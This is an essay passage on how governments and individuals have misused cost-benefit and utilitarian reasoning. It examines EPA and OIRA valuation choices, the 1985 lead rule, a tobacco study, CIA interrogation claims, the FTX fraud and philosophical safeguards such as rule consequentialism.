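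The budget office had asked nine outside experts to review the draft. One of them, Blomquist, later collected their comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) and concluded that most had opposed the draft's main changes. Blomquist was a party to the dispute and chose the quotations, but they support much of that conclusion.

Several reviewers said that a discount rate of 1.7 per cent implied a precision nobody had. Christina Romer and Cordes pointed out that central banks had held interest rates down for years, so recent bond yields were a poor guide to the long run. Kenneth Gillingham added that poor households rarely buy government bonds. The reviewers mostly suggested rates between 2 and 3 per cent, with some alternatives as high as 5.

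Blomquist read six of the nine as wanting the main analysis to focus on Americans or at least to show their gains separately. W. Kip Viscusi wrote that the objective of American policy "is not to promote worldwide social welfare". Cordes suggested a compromise in which agencies could report the full worldwide figure separately as an upper limit, because Americans are willing to pay something to prevent harm abroad, though probably less than a dollar for each dollar of harm. Gillingham dissented because he thought a global effect needed a global analysis. He also thought a simple domestic figure would mislead even about American interests, because it would ignore Americans overseas and how other countries respond.

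The income-weighting proposal set η, the rate at which extra money loses value as income rises, at 1.4. A dollar for someone on half the average income would count as about $2.60. This would bring cost–benefit analysis closer to a utilitarian calculation, but nearly all the reviewers wanted the unweighted result to come first. Cordes argued that a single weighted total would mix two questions, how large the gains are and who gets them, and that politicians should answer the second. Joseph Aldy and Viscusi pointed out that agencies already use one average value for preventing a death, whatever the victim's income. This favours the poor, who can't afford to pay as much for safety, so adding an income weight could count the same concern twice.

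The budget office raised its discount rate slightly but kept the worldwide approach and the weights. Under Trump, the office did not follow the reviewers either. In the comments that Blomquist quotes, no reviewer defends a 7 per cent rate, and Gillingham advised against returning to it.

The pattern fits motivated reasoning, but timing alone can't prove it. Interest rates had fallen far since 2003, and the median rate recommended by specialists in Drupp's survey was 2 per cent years before the Biden administration adopted it, so an honest official could have made the same change. But each administration went further in its preferred direction than most of the reviewers would have gone, which is more suspicious.

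### Fine particles and ozone in 2026

Discount rates matter less for air pollution, because much of the harm comes within years. Fine particles, which are narrower than 2.5 micrometres, can enter the bloodstream and contribute to heart attacks and early deaths. Ozone, the main ingredient of smog, damages the lungs. Economists value a reduction in deaths by looking at what people pay for small reductions in risk. If people will pay $10 each to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, 100,000 of them would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. That example comes from Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, which adds that reducing deaths from these two pollutants has for decades accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation.

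On 12 January 2026 the EPA announced that it would no longer put a money value on those benefits. The announcement appeared in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on new gas turbines. The agency wrote that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It would keep counting tons of pollution but would not price the effects until it was confident enough in its models.

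It did price the effects on industry, in millions of 2024 dollars:

| | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stricter limits on some turbines | 19.4 | 15.5 |
| Savings from looser limits on others | 53.2 to 106.4 | 21.5 to 43.0 |
| Net saving | 33.8 to 87.0 | 6.0 to 27.5 |
| Health effects | no figure | no figure |

The rows of the table also cover different periods. The savings include 30 years of cheaper fuel for each turbine, but the costs of the stricter limits stop in 2032. The EPA acknowledged leaving out running costs and cuts in pollution after that date. If those running costs continued at their 2032 level of about $3.1 million a year until each turbine was 30 years old, they would add roughly $45 million at a 3 per cent discount rate and $22 million at 7 per cent. The lower estimates of the savings would then no longer cover the costs at either rate. The EPA thinks its cost figures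 are probably too high, so the rule may still save industry money, but this is less certain than the table suggests.

The omitted health effects could be of a similar size. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the Biden administration's 2024 draft was estimated to bring up to $670 million in health benefits. According to E&E News' *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards*, the draft would have cut nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, by almost 2,700 tons in 2032, and the final rule will cut them by up to about 300 tons. If the health benefits shrank in proportion, the final rule would bring at most about $75 million.

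This crude estimate uses an average value per ton, the kind of shortcut that the EPA now distrusts. The EPA has a fair point, because a ton of nitrogen oxides does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert, and an average doesn't reflect the difference. The EPA also doubts the estimated benefits of cleaning air that already meets the legal standard, where effects are harder to measure.

Resources for the Future replies that the EPA had published ranges, alternative assumptions and confidence limits for decades, and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly approved its methods. The legal standard is a policy judgement about an adequate margin of safety, and most expert reviews have found no level of fine particles below which the risk disappears. The EPA listed the discount rate among the uncertainties that made health benefits hard to price, but it still published costs, which are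 also uncertain, and dealt with the discount rate there by printing two columns.

An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency still considers health: "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering." Richard Revesz, a law professor who oversaw regulatory review under Biden, told NPR (in a report carried by GBH) that officials find it easier to ignore a benefit when only the costs have a dollar figure. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, said in the same report that the law requires the agency to consider both costs and benefits but doesn't specify how. He said a sophisticated analysis has to try to put a dollar value on both.

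### What followed

In February 2026 the EPA repealed the stricter limits it set in 2024 on mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal plants, again without putting a dollar value on the health effects. The National Law Review describes this as another reversal in a long dispute over side benefits, such as the reduction in fine particles that comes from controlling mercury. The EPA gave these benefits little weight in 2020, relied on them in part in 2023 and 2024, and argued in 2026 that they should not drive the analysis.

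In this case, publishing the full calculation might have helped the administration justify repeal. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that in 2024 the EPA estimated the stricter limits would bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, and would cost $860 million. The benefits given a dollar value were half the costs, and the Biden administration had adopted the limits anyway. The refusal to put a dollar value on health effects therefore looks more like a general policy than a tactic for winning each case, although a general policy of leaving out benefits will favour repeal more often than not.

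On 14 September 2026 the EPA repealed most of the 2024 carbon limits for power plants, claiming savings of up to $310 billion in a fact sheet (EPA, 2026) that gave no figure for harm to health or the climate. Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards for Power Plants* had already estimated that repeal would leave the country $128.9 billion worse off by 2050, counting only health and the finances of the power sector. In *EPA power plant emissions rollback challenged by former officials in both parties*, Gardenswartz (2026) reported that within days the repeal was in court and a former Republican head of the EPA had called it a threat to public health.

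### Lead in petrol, 1985

The same kind of calculation once went against what a government was inclined to do. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order on cost–benefit analysis was part of a drive to reduce regulation, and early in his first term officials considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol. In 1982 the EPA instead limited leaded petrol to 1.10 grams of lead per gallon and expected lead use to fall as old cars left the road.

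Lead use in petrol fell more slowly than expected. An agency press release, EPA (1985), reported that 16 per cent of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which was cheaper and ruined their pollution controls. The forecast of lead use for 1988 had risen by 67 per cent. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, by the EPA economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), estimated the effects of a stricter limit. In March 1985 the agency cut the limit by about 90 per cent, to 0.10 grams, effective from the start of 1986.

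The EPA expected almost a million fewer cases of high lead levels in blood between 1985 and 1992, and savings of about $6 billion from lower medical costs, less exhaust pollution and cheaper car maintenance. The agency was still asking for evidence on whether lead raised adults' blood pressure, and its published list of savings did not include that effect. It left out an uncertain benefit, as it would in 2026, but the benefits it priced were enough to support the stricter rule.

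The lead calculation was hard to manipulate because its time horizons were short. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 per cent reduces the present value of a benefit seven years away by only 23 per cent, so an official who disliked the lead rule could not have defeated it just by choosing a high rate. Drivers would also save money on repairs, so the case for the rule did not depend entirely on putting a price on children's health.

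The EPA later reviewed 15 of its own analyses and concluded that they had led to stricter rules as often as to weaker ones. The most dramatic example was the lead analysis, which increased net benefits by $6.7 billion. One famous success doesn't show how often analyses change politicians' decisions, and the agency had an interest in defending its methods. But the lead rule is enough to refute the claim that such calculations can only justify what a government already wants.

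The total still did not show who would pay or who would benefit. Argonne National Laboratory's *Effects on minority and low-income households of the EPA proposal* found that low-income and Hispanic households with vehicles were more likely than average to own one that needed leaded petrol, so their costs would be comparatively high. A utilitarian would give those costs extra weight. Many of the same families might also gain most from lower exposure to lead.

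### Whether publication helped critics

The changes in the carbon figures were much easier to see because the government published its inputs. Anyone can read that the 2019 estimate used a 7 per cent discount rate and counted only damage within the United States, then restore the earlier assumptions and calculate how much each one mattered. If officials had simply declared that climate damage was small, critics would have had to guess at their reasons.

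Opponents of stricter rules can use published inputs too. After the lead decision, a consultancy applied the EPA's estimated benefit of $3,500 per affected child to a proposal for tighter limits on lead in outdoor air. By its count, only 1,244 children would benefit, for a total gain of $4.4 million. The EPA could dispute the number of children but could hardly reject its own $3,500 estimate.

An agency's figures can also contradict its leaders. E&E News' *Zeldin says he's saving industry. EPA documents tell a different story* compared the 2025 proposal to repeal the carbon limits with claims by EPA head Lee Zeldin. The agency's analysis showed that the limits would have imposed only modest costs on the power sector, and that their benefits substantially exceeded those costs even without counting climate damage. Reilly (2026) found a similar conflict over mercury. Leaders spoke of rescuing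 American energy, but the agency's analysts found no effect on electricity prices or on coal's long decline.

The published figures made the changes visible but did not prevent the administration from withdrawing the social cost of carbon or dropping the value of cleaner air. In March 2026 environmental groups challenged the turbine rule in court, and the Environmental Defense Fund told the EPA that leaving out the benefits was "a material error". The oil and gas industry also challenged the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026).

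Courts have protected one important standard without relying on a dollar estimate of its benefits. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to strike down the stricter 2024 limit on fine particles in outdoor air (King, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*, 2026). In July another court gave the EPA until February 2027 to name the areas that violate it (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). The EPA had promoted the limit with an estimate of up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. But the Clean Air Act requires the agency to set such limits to protect health, regardless of cost, so a later administration can't weaken them just by changing the discount rate or leaving out a benefit.

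Where the law allows regulators to consider costs, the new policy makes it harder to object, because critics must now estimate the monetary value of the health benefits themselves. But Michael Brauer, an expert on air pollution and health, says in *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* (Samantaroy, 2026) that judges will probably want to see both costs and benefits, and that the EPA may find weaker rules harder to defend if it can show only the costs.

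## Case reports: a tobacco study, interrogation after 2001 and the FTX fraud

Official records show which figures a government changed, but single cases are more likely to show how particular people got from a calculation to a harmful act. In 2001 a study for a tobacco company drew outrage because it counted smokers' early deaths as savings to the state. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials defended harsh interrogation by pointing to the lives it had supposedly saved. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed after its founder, the only person in these cases who claimed to be following utilitarianism, had taken billions of dollars from customers.

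### Smokers' deaths in the Czech budget

According to CNN (2001), the Czech branch of Philip Morris commissioned a study in response to the Czech health ministry's statement that smoking cost the state more than it raised. The study, *Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic* (2000), by the management consultancy Arthur D. Little, put the state's net gain from smoking in 1999 at 5,815 million crowns, or about $147 million.

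| Effect on public budgets | Millions of crowns |
|---|---|
| Taxes and customs duties on tobacco | +20,270 |
| Savings from smokers' early deaths | +1,193 |
| Health care for smokers and people who breathed their smoke | −12,564 |
| Sick pay, lost income tax and fires | −3,083 |
| Net gain (after rounding) | +5,815 |

Most of the gain came from the taxes, though the philosopher Sandel, in *Justice*, attributes it to smokers' early deaths. Without any savings from those deaths, the state would still have gained about 4,620 million crowns. The discount rate hardly mattered, because the pension and housing savings all fell within about three years of a smoker's death.

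The consultants probably overstated the tax revenue from smoking. They included 3,521 million crowns of value-added tax on the tobacco duties, but the state would have collected that tax anyway if smokers had spent the same money on other goods taxed at the same rate. In that case, its gain from smoking would fall to about 2,300 million crowns. *Critique of the Philip Morris study of the cost of smoking* finds that correcting just one of the study's errors turns the gain into a loss of at least $373 million a year.

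Even a perfect budget calculation would have left out most of what matters to a utilitarian, because it counted effects on public budgets instead of effects on people. A smoker who died at 68 appeared as a smaller bill for pensions and hospitals, and the years he lost did not appear at all. The study's own figures make it possible to put them back. It assumed that smoking caused 22,000 deaths in 1999 and cost the average smoker 5.23 years of life:

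22,000 × 5.23 = 115,060 years of life

5,815 million ÷ 115,060 = about 50,500 crowns per year of life

So the gain disappears if a year of a smoker's life is worth more than 50,500 crowns, or roughly $1,300. The consultants estimated that an average worker paid 86,800 crowns a year in income tax and social and health contributions. If we value a year of life at 500,000 crowns, as an illustration, the lost years are worth 57,530 million crowns and the net loss is about 51,700 million, nearly nine times the claimed gain.

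Ščasný and Alberini (2012), in *Valuation of Mortality Risk Attributable to Climate Change*, asked Czechs what they would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The answers implied that preventing one death was worth about €2.4 million. The break-even value in the tobacco study is about 264,000 crowns per death, or less than $7,000. The comparison is rough because the survey came a decade later and covered deaths in general, but the gap is far too wide for those differences to justify the study's result. Researchers studying the costs of tobacco now often include such values. *Evolving methodology of national tobacco control investment cases* describes a method that puts a price on every lost year of life, so that the deaths of people outside the workforce count too.

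A full utilitarian calculation would also include the pain of illness, the grief of families, the money smokers paid in tax and the pleasure they got from smoking. A tobacco company could argue that smokers know the risks and smoke anyway, so the pleasure must be worth more to them than the years they lose. This argument is weak for people who started as teenagers, or who want to stop and can't.

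Sandel concludes that the study "simply misapplies" utilitarian principles, but the consultants had not claimed to apply them. They wrote that their results could not show whether smoking was good or bad for the individual or society. The company misused the study by making its narrow calculation part of a broader argument. According to CBS News' *Philip Morris Admits 'Terrible Mistake'*, the study was part of an effort to lobby against stricter rules on cigarettes. Sandel says the company wanted to prevent a tax increase, but the study was a poor argument against one, since a higher tax would have increased the state's gain as long as most smokers kept smoking.

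The study caused an outcry when the Wall Street Journal reported on it in July 2001. An anti-smoking group ran advertisements showing a corpse with a $1,227 price tag on its toe, the amount the state supposedly saved on each death. The company first defended the work as a "classical economic study", but apologised within about two weeks. *Philip Morris Apologizes for Smokers Report*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes it as apologising for "a complete and unacceptable disregard of basic human values". The company also cancelled plans for similar studies in four other countries. Because the consultants had listed their inputs, critics could see what was missing and redo the calculation.

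### Lives saved by interrogation

After September 2001 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons. It subjected some of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, such as waterboarding and keeping prisoners awake for days. Dick Cheney, then vice president, argued that harsh interrogation had helped prevent another attack on the United States. Sandel says this argument rests on utilitarian logic, because it weighs the pain of a few prisoners against the deaths of many people.

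To complete the calculation, a utilitarian has to know how many more lives the harsh methods saved than other methods would have. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people, and harsh interrogation gives a 30 per cent chance of learning enough to stop it. An advocate might credit the interrogators with saving an expected 300 lives. But if ordinary questioning and other sources would have given a 28 per cent chance, harsh interrogation adds very little:

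(0.30 − 0.28) × 1,000 = 20 lives

If the other methods would have given a 35 per cent chance of success, using harsh interrogation instead leads to 50 more expected deaths. This could happen if prisoners in pain invent plots and agents waste time investigating them.

The main American inquiry and the CIA disagreed about this comparison. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) is the public summary of a classified review. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that the committee spent more than five years analysing about 6.3 million pages of documents. The committee concluded that the interrogation techniques were "not an effective means of obtaining accurate information or gaining detainee cooperation". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate committee report on CIA interrogations*,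 the committee also said that they led to false confessions and produced no useful intelligence about imminent attacks.

The committee examined 20 successes that the CIA had often credited to the techniques. In some cases, it found no link between the success and anything a prisoner had said during or after harsh interrogation. In the rest, it found that the CIA already had the information from other sources, or that the prisoner had given it before the harsh interrogation began.

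In a reply published at the same time, the CIA admitted that it had managed the programme badly, especially at first, but maintained that prisoners who had undergone the techniques gave information that helped to stop attacks, capture terrorists and save lives. It took no position on whether interrogators could have got the same information in another way, and its director, John Brennan, called the answer unknowable.

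The record of the search for Osama bin Laden could support both accounts. The CIA found him by tracing his courier. In its reply, the agency stressed that one prisoner had revealed the courier's role after harsh interrogation. The committee answered that the most accurate information about the courier from any prisoner had come from a different man, before interrogators used harsh methods on him. Both statements can be true, but only the committee's addresses whether those methods were necessary.

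If nobody can know whether the CIA could have obtained the same intelligence without the techniques, the agency had no basis for repeatedly telling the White House and the Justice Department that it could not have. A utilitarian can act on a rough estimate when nobody has a better one, but an honest estimate would have weighed the certain harm to the prisoners against an extra benefit that had a substantial chance of being zero.

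Republican senators on the committee took no part in the study, and six of them wrote that they had "no doubt" that the programme had saved lives. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes them citing Brennan's earlier description of the study as a "prosecutor's brief". Time reports that current and former intelligence officials also disputed its conclusions. It is fair to criticise the committee's staff for relying on documents and not interviewing the CIA officers involved. But documents are better evidence than memories on the central question, because a dated cable can show whether the agency had a fact before it interrogated a prisoner.

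Whether utilitarianism endorses harsh interrogation depends on these facts. Sandel notes that some utilitarians oppose torture because people in pain give unreliable information, and because enemies may treat captured soldiers worse in return. He also doubts that people who accept torture in the ticking bomb case are reasoning as utilitarians, since they may feel that a terrorist deserves to suffer. To test this, he imagines that the only way to make the terrorist talk is to torture his innocent young daughter. The calculation is much the same, but far fewer people would approve. Public support for harsh interrogation may therefore have depended partly on beliefs about guilt that have no place in a utilitarian calculation. Those beliefs could also be wrong, since the committee found that at least 26 of the 119 people the CIA held did not meet the official standard for detention.

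If the committee was right, most of the misuse consisted of giving other people false information. The committee said that the CIA overstated the benefits of the interrogations, which were "far worse than the CIA represented to policymakers and others". An official who honestly weighed the benefits against the harms would still have got the wrong answer.

President Obama ended the use of the techniques in January 2009, and in 2015 Congress restricted interrogators to methods in the army's field manual. People still disagree about whether the programme saved lives.

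### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and said he wanted to make money to give most of it away. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded ten months before FTX collapsed, he agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that he was a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian". He also said he felt strongly that a Benthamite should be neutral about risks to social welfare, which means judging a gamble only by its expected value.

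Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. He first wanted to be sure that the second Earth would double the total value, since people might have settled it eventually anyway. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence".

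The same calculation works for money. Each round multiplies expected wealth by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who starts with 1 unit and stakes everything each time faces these odds:

| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | Wealth after winning every round | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million | 1.49 |

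Ten rounds therefore raise expected wealth by 22 per cent and leave a 0.12 per cent chance of having anything. Playing another round always has a higher expected value than stopping, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. Even someone who cares only about expected value therefore has to reject playing for ever, but has no best point at which to quit.

If the stakes are whole worlds, Bankman-Fried described standard utilitarianism correctly. It is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, so it implies that one should take the bet every round. Only a version with an upper limit on value would eventually imply that one should stop.

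If the stakes are money, utilitarianism gives much less support to the bet, because of η, the rate at which extra money loses value as a person or a charity gets richer. On the usual formula, one round of double or nothing is worth playing only if

0.51 × 2^(1 − η) is greater than 1

which requires η to be below about 0.03. If η is 0.5, one round cuts the expected good by 28 per cent. A gambler who wanted the fastest long-run growth would stake only 2 per cent of their wealth each time, a rule known as the Kelly criterion.

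Some effective altruists had argued that donors should take bigger risks than people who spend money on themselves. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* quotes an example from the introduction to a podcast interview with Bankman-Fried. The choice is between a certain $1 billion and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of nothing and an expected value of $1.5 billion, which implies a 10 per cent chance of $15 billion. The introduction argued that someone spending the money on themselves should take the certain billion, but that a donor might "swing for the fences". By the same formula, the gamble does more expected good only if η is below 0.15.

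That can be reasonable for a small donor, whose gifts hardly affect how much good the next dollar does. It was much less reasonable for Bankman-Fried, whom 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produced the podcast, called the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. If he lost everything, many of those projects would lose their funding at once. He told Cowen that he could see billions of dollars a year "spent extremely effectively", which would keep η low, but also that people would first have to find new ways to spend it.

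These arguments concern what people may do with their own money. FTX's customers had not agreed to any bet.

### The conviction and the appeal

Alameda used FTX customers' deposits for investments, property and political donations. When customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay them. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

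Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and dated Bankman-Fried, testified against him in October 2023. She said he had told her he was a utilitarian, and that he thought attempts to justify rules against lying and stealing within utilitarianism did not work. She said he believed the only moral rule that mattered was to maximise utility, and that this had made her more willing to lie and steal.

The jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy the following month. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan found that he had repeatedly committed perjury and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, presents the double-or-nothing exchange alongside Kaplan's remark at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried would have bet all life on earth on a coin toss.

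Bankman-Fried's appeal argued partly that Kaplan had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and would have repaid people in time. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes its ruling that the crime took place when he moved customers' money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". The law therefore does not let people defend a fraud by its expected value, even if they calculated it sincerely.

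Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he asked the Supreme Court in September to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order.

### Misled, mistaken or dishonest

Ellison's testimony is the best evidence that utilitarianism misled Bankman-Fried. If she was right, he had considered and rejected the rules that most utilitarians recommend. A crude calculation could also seem to favour theft, since a dollar may do more good for a poor family than for a customer speculating in cryptocurrency. But Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, and blaming his philosophy made her own conduct easier to explain. Her account of his views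 does fit what he had said publicly before anyone accused him of fraud.

Many effective altruists thought Bankman-Fried had misapplied the theory. William MacAskill, who had encouraged him to earn money for charity, wrote days after the collapse that effective altruists had long stressed honesty and respect for ordinary moral limits. He wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he "must have thought he was above such considerations". MacAskill also acknowledged that ideas he had spent his career promoting had earned Bankman-Fried and FTX some of their goodwill. 80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example of an ambitious career, and on 17 November 2022 it added a note saying it no longer endorsed this.

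The utilitarian calculation supports MacAskill's reading, because anyone considering the fraud would have had to count the customers' losses, the chance of discovery, the damage to every charity that depended on FTX and the harm to public trust in effective altruism. Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in the movement, had already warned that trying to maximise anything is dangerous, and argued that effective altruists needed moderation and respect for ordinary moral rules.

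But this reading doesn't completely clear utilitarianism of blame. Cowen described Bankman-Fried's mother as a famous consequentialist, and Bankman-Fried himself could discuss paradoxes of infinite value in detail. If someone so familiar with utilitarianism could misapply it so badly, understanding the theory is weak protection against misusing it. Defenders can still blame his decision procedure, since he seems to have relied on case-by-case calculation in the kind of situation where they recommend firm rules.

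The third reading is that Sam Bankman-Fried was an ordinary fraudster who used philosophy as a cover. In messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper in November 2022, he agreed that his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, though he added that this wasn't all of it. He later said he had been talking about companies' public relations. The appeals court wrote that he had treated FTX as "his own personal piggy bank", and people commit frauds every year that have nothing to do with utilitarianism.

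Bankman-Fried's spending doesn't settle whether he was motivated by greed or utilitarianism. Luxury property in the Bahamas suggests greed, but a utilitarian might also make investments and political donations. In the interview with Cowen, he said he was funding a group that lobbied for pandemic preparedness and that his brother was heavily involved in it. That money could have served the public, his family's standing or both.

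These readings can all be partly true. Bankman-Fried may have wanted wealth and influence, believed he would use them well, and seen utilitarianism as a reason not to worry about the rules in his way. The least speculative evidence of misuse is Ellison's sworn testimony that his arguments changed how she behaved. If they did, they helped to recruit an accomplice, whether or not he believed them.

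### Cases without a comparison group

People remember all three cases because they went badly wrong, so the cases are a poor guide to how often utilitarian reasoning goes wrong. Suppose 2,000 company founders are utilitarians and 98,000 are not, and one in 1,000 in each group commits a major fraud. There will be 2 utilitarian fraudsters and 98 others. Someone who collects frauds with a utilitarian justification will find both utilitarians and may conclude that the theory is dangerous, even though utilitarians committed fraud at the same rate as everyone else.

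Reporting can add to the error. Journalists wrote about Bankman-Fried's moral philosophy because he had discussed it in interviews. They have less reason to investigate the moral views of a fraudster who never mentioned them, so a loyal employee's lie to protect the firm may never be recorded as a failure of the ethics of loyalty.

It is also hard to decide which of these cases to attribute to utilitarianism, so critics and defenders can reach different counts of its failures. Arthur D. Little disclaimed any judgement about society's welfare. Supporters of harsh interrogation combined claims about lives saved with appeals to guilt and national loyalty. Bankman-Fried said he was a utilitarian, but his later messages cast doubt on his sincerity.

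Cases are better evidence about how misuse happens. The tobacco study left out the people who died, the CIA claimed benefits that it could not separate from those of other methods, and Bankman-Fried staked money that belonged to his customers. One well-documented case can also refute a sweeping claim. If Ellison's testimony is accurate, the FTX case refutes the claim that people who understand utilitarianism never use it to excuse serious wrongdoing.

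To find out whether utilitarians behave worse than other people, researchers would need a list of all frauds above a certain size over a fixed period, with evidence of each offender's moral views from before the fraud came to light. They would then have to compare those views with the views of honest people in similar jobs. No such comparison exists for utilitarianism or any of its rivals.

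## Safeguards that defenders propose, and how they have performed

Few utilitarians would have advised Sam Bankman-Fried to calculate whether to take his customers' money. They say that good utilitarian practice relies on firm moral rules, inputs fixed before anyone knows the result, and checking forecasts against what happened. The best evidence on such safeguards comes from road and rail projects, where researchers have compared hundreds of cost estimates with the final costs. None of the safeguards removes discretion entirely, because someone still has to choose the rule, the threshold or the past projects to compare. But that choice is usually harder to abuse if it is made once, in public and for everyone, than if it is made privately in each case.

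### Two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), Hare divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, that their upbringing has built into their characters. At the critical level, they settle conflicts between principles by describing the situation without naming anyone and asking which judgement they could accept in every person's position. Hare thinks only a judgement that does the best, all in all, for everyone can pass this test, so critical thinking gives the same answers as applying utilitarianism directly to each act.

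Hare wanted people to rely on the intuitive level in most of life, partly because they "may easily 'cook'" their critical thinking to suit themselves. A man in trouble persuades himself that a lie will help him a lot and do others little harm, when an impartial view would show that the indirect harm is larger. Hare disliked the phrase "rules of thumb" because an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt. In one of his examples, a traveller hides a young woman in his luggage to get her out of East Germany and lies to the border guards. The traveller is certain that he ought to lie but still feels guilty, and Hare thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. Guilt makes exceptions unpleasant even when nobody is watching, so it offers some protection against private excuses, which disclosure can't prevent.

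The protection weakens when people ask whether a rule fits their situation. Hare admits that if this question can arise when two rules conflict, "it can arise in any case". *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* (McDonough 1992) argues that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people would very often have to return to critical thinking. Someone looking for an excuse could then nearly always find a conflict. For example, an engineer who exaggerates a flood risk can tell himself that he is choosing between honesty and protecting lives.

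Hooker's rule consequentialism gives rules a larger role, because they determine which acts are wrong. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard, 2022) quotes a version in which nearly everyone in each new generation would internalise the rules, and the worst off get some priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) calls this kind of theory "full" rule consequentialism, and calls a theory "partial" if people use its rules only to make decisions. If a lie turns out well, the liar can say on the partial view that he did the right thing, but on the full view the lie was still wrong if the best rules forbade it.

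Hooker's rules include an exception for preventing disasters, which overrides the bans on lying, stealing and killing. Woollard accepts that it will sometimes be indeterminate whether an outcome is bad enough to count, and argues that this counts in the theory's favour. Ordinary morality is similarly vague. Most people would lie to save a hundred lives but not to spare someone a headache, and few could say exactly where the line falls. But an advocate can exploit the vagueness by calling an ordinary loss a disaster. The exception still limits abuse, because the advocate cannot justify a lie by claiming a slight net benefit.

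### Is it "rule worship" to keep a rule?

In Smart and Williams, Smart called it "rule worship" to keep a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. He argued that even if the rule is usually best, that doesn't justify keeping it in such a case. He also rejected the defence that it is better for everyone to keep the rule than for nobody to, because some people could keep it while others broke it.

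The best answer is that people seldom know whether breaking a promise would do good. Suppose someone feels sure on 100 occasions that it would. On 30 of those occasions they are right, and breaking the promise gains 10 units of well-being each time. On the other 70, it loses 10 units each time.

- break the promise every time: 300 − 700 = −400
- keep it every time: 0
- break it only on the right 30 occasions: +300

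Smart is right that the last policy is the best. But people can't follow it, because they feel equally sure on all 100 occasions, and keeping the promise is the better of the two policies they can follow. An exceptionless rule can therefore be a reasonable response to evidence that people's confidence is unreliable. If there were a dependable sign of the 30 good occasions, the rule should make an exception when it is present. Preferably, others could check the sign, as they could check whether the other person had agreed to release you from the promise.

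The same arithmetic shows why people reopen rules when the stakes look high. If a justified exception would gain 1,000 units and a mistaken one would still lose only 10, breaking the promise is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 1 per cent. A utilitarian whose only reason for a rule is a 70 per cent error rate will therefore abandon it once somebody claims a large enough benefit, as Pascal gave in to the mugger. To keep the rule, the utilitarian needs reason to think that people who claim enormous benefits are wrong much more often than that, or that their mistakes do enormous harm. Both are plausible for killing and large frauds. If the benefit were enormous and nearly certain, following an exceptionless rule would lead to avoidable deaths, and Smart's objection would stand.

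The evidence for relying on rules is mostly indirect. Experiments on excuses suggest that people calculate in their own favour, but the experiments didn't compare people who follow strict rules with people who calculate. Philosophers also disagree about whether people would stop trusting one another if they knew everyone might lie or steal whenever it seemed for the best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Harsanyi and others argued that trust would break down, while Singer and Lewis argued it would not.

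### Punishing torture even if it saves lives

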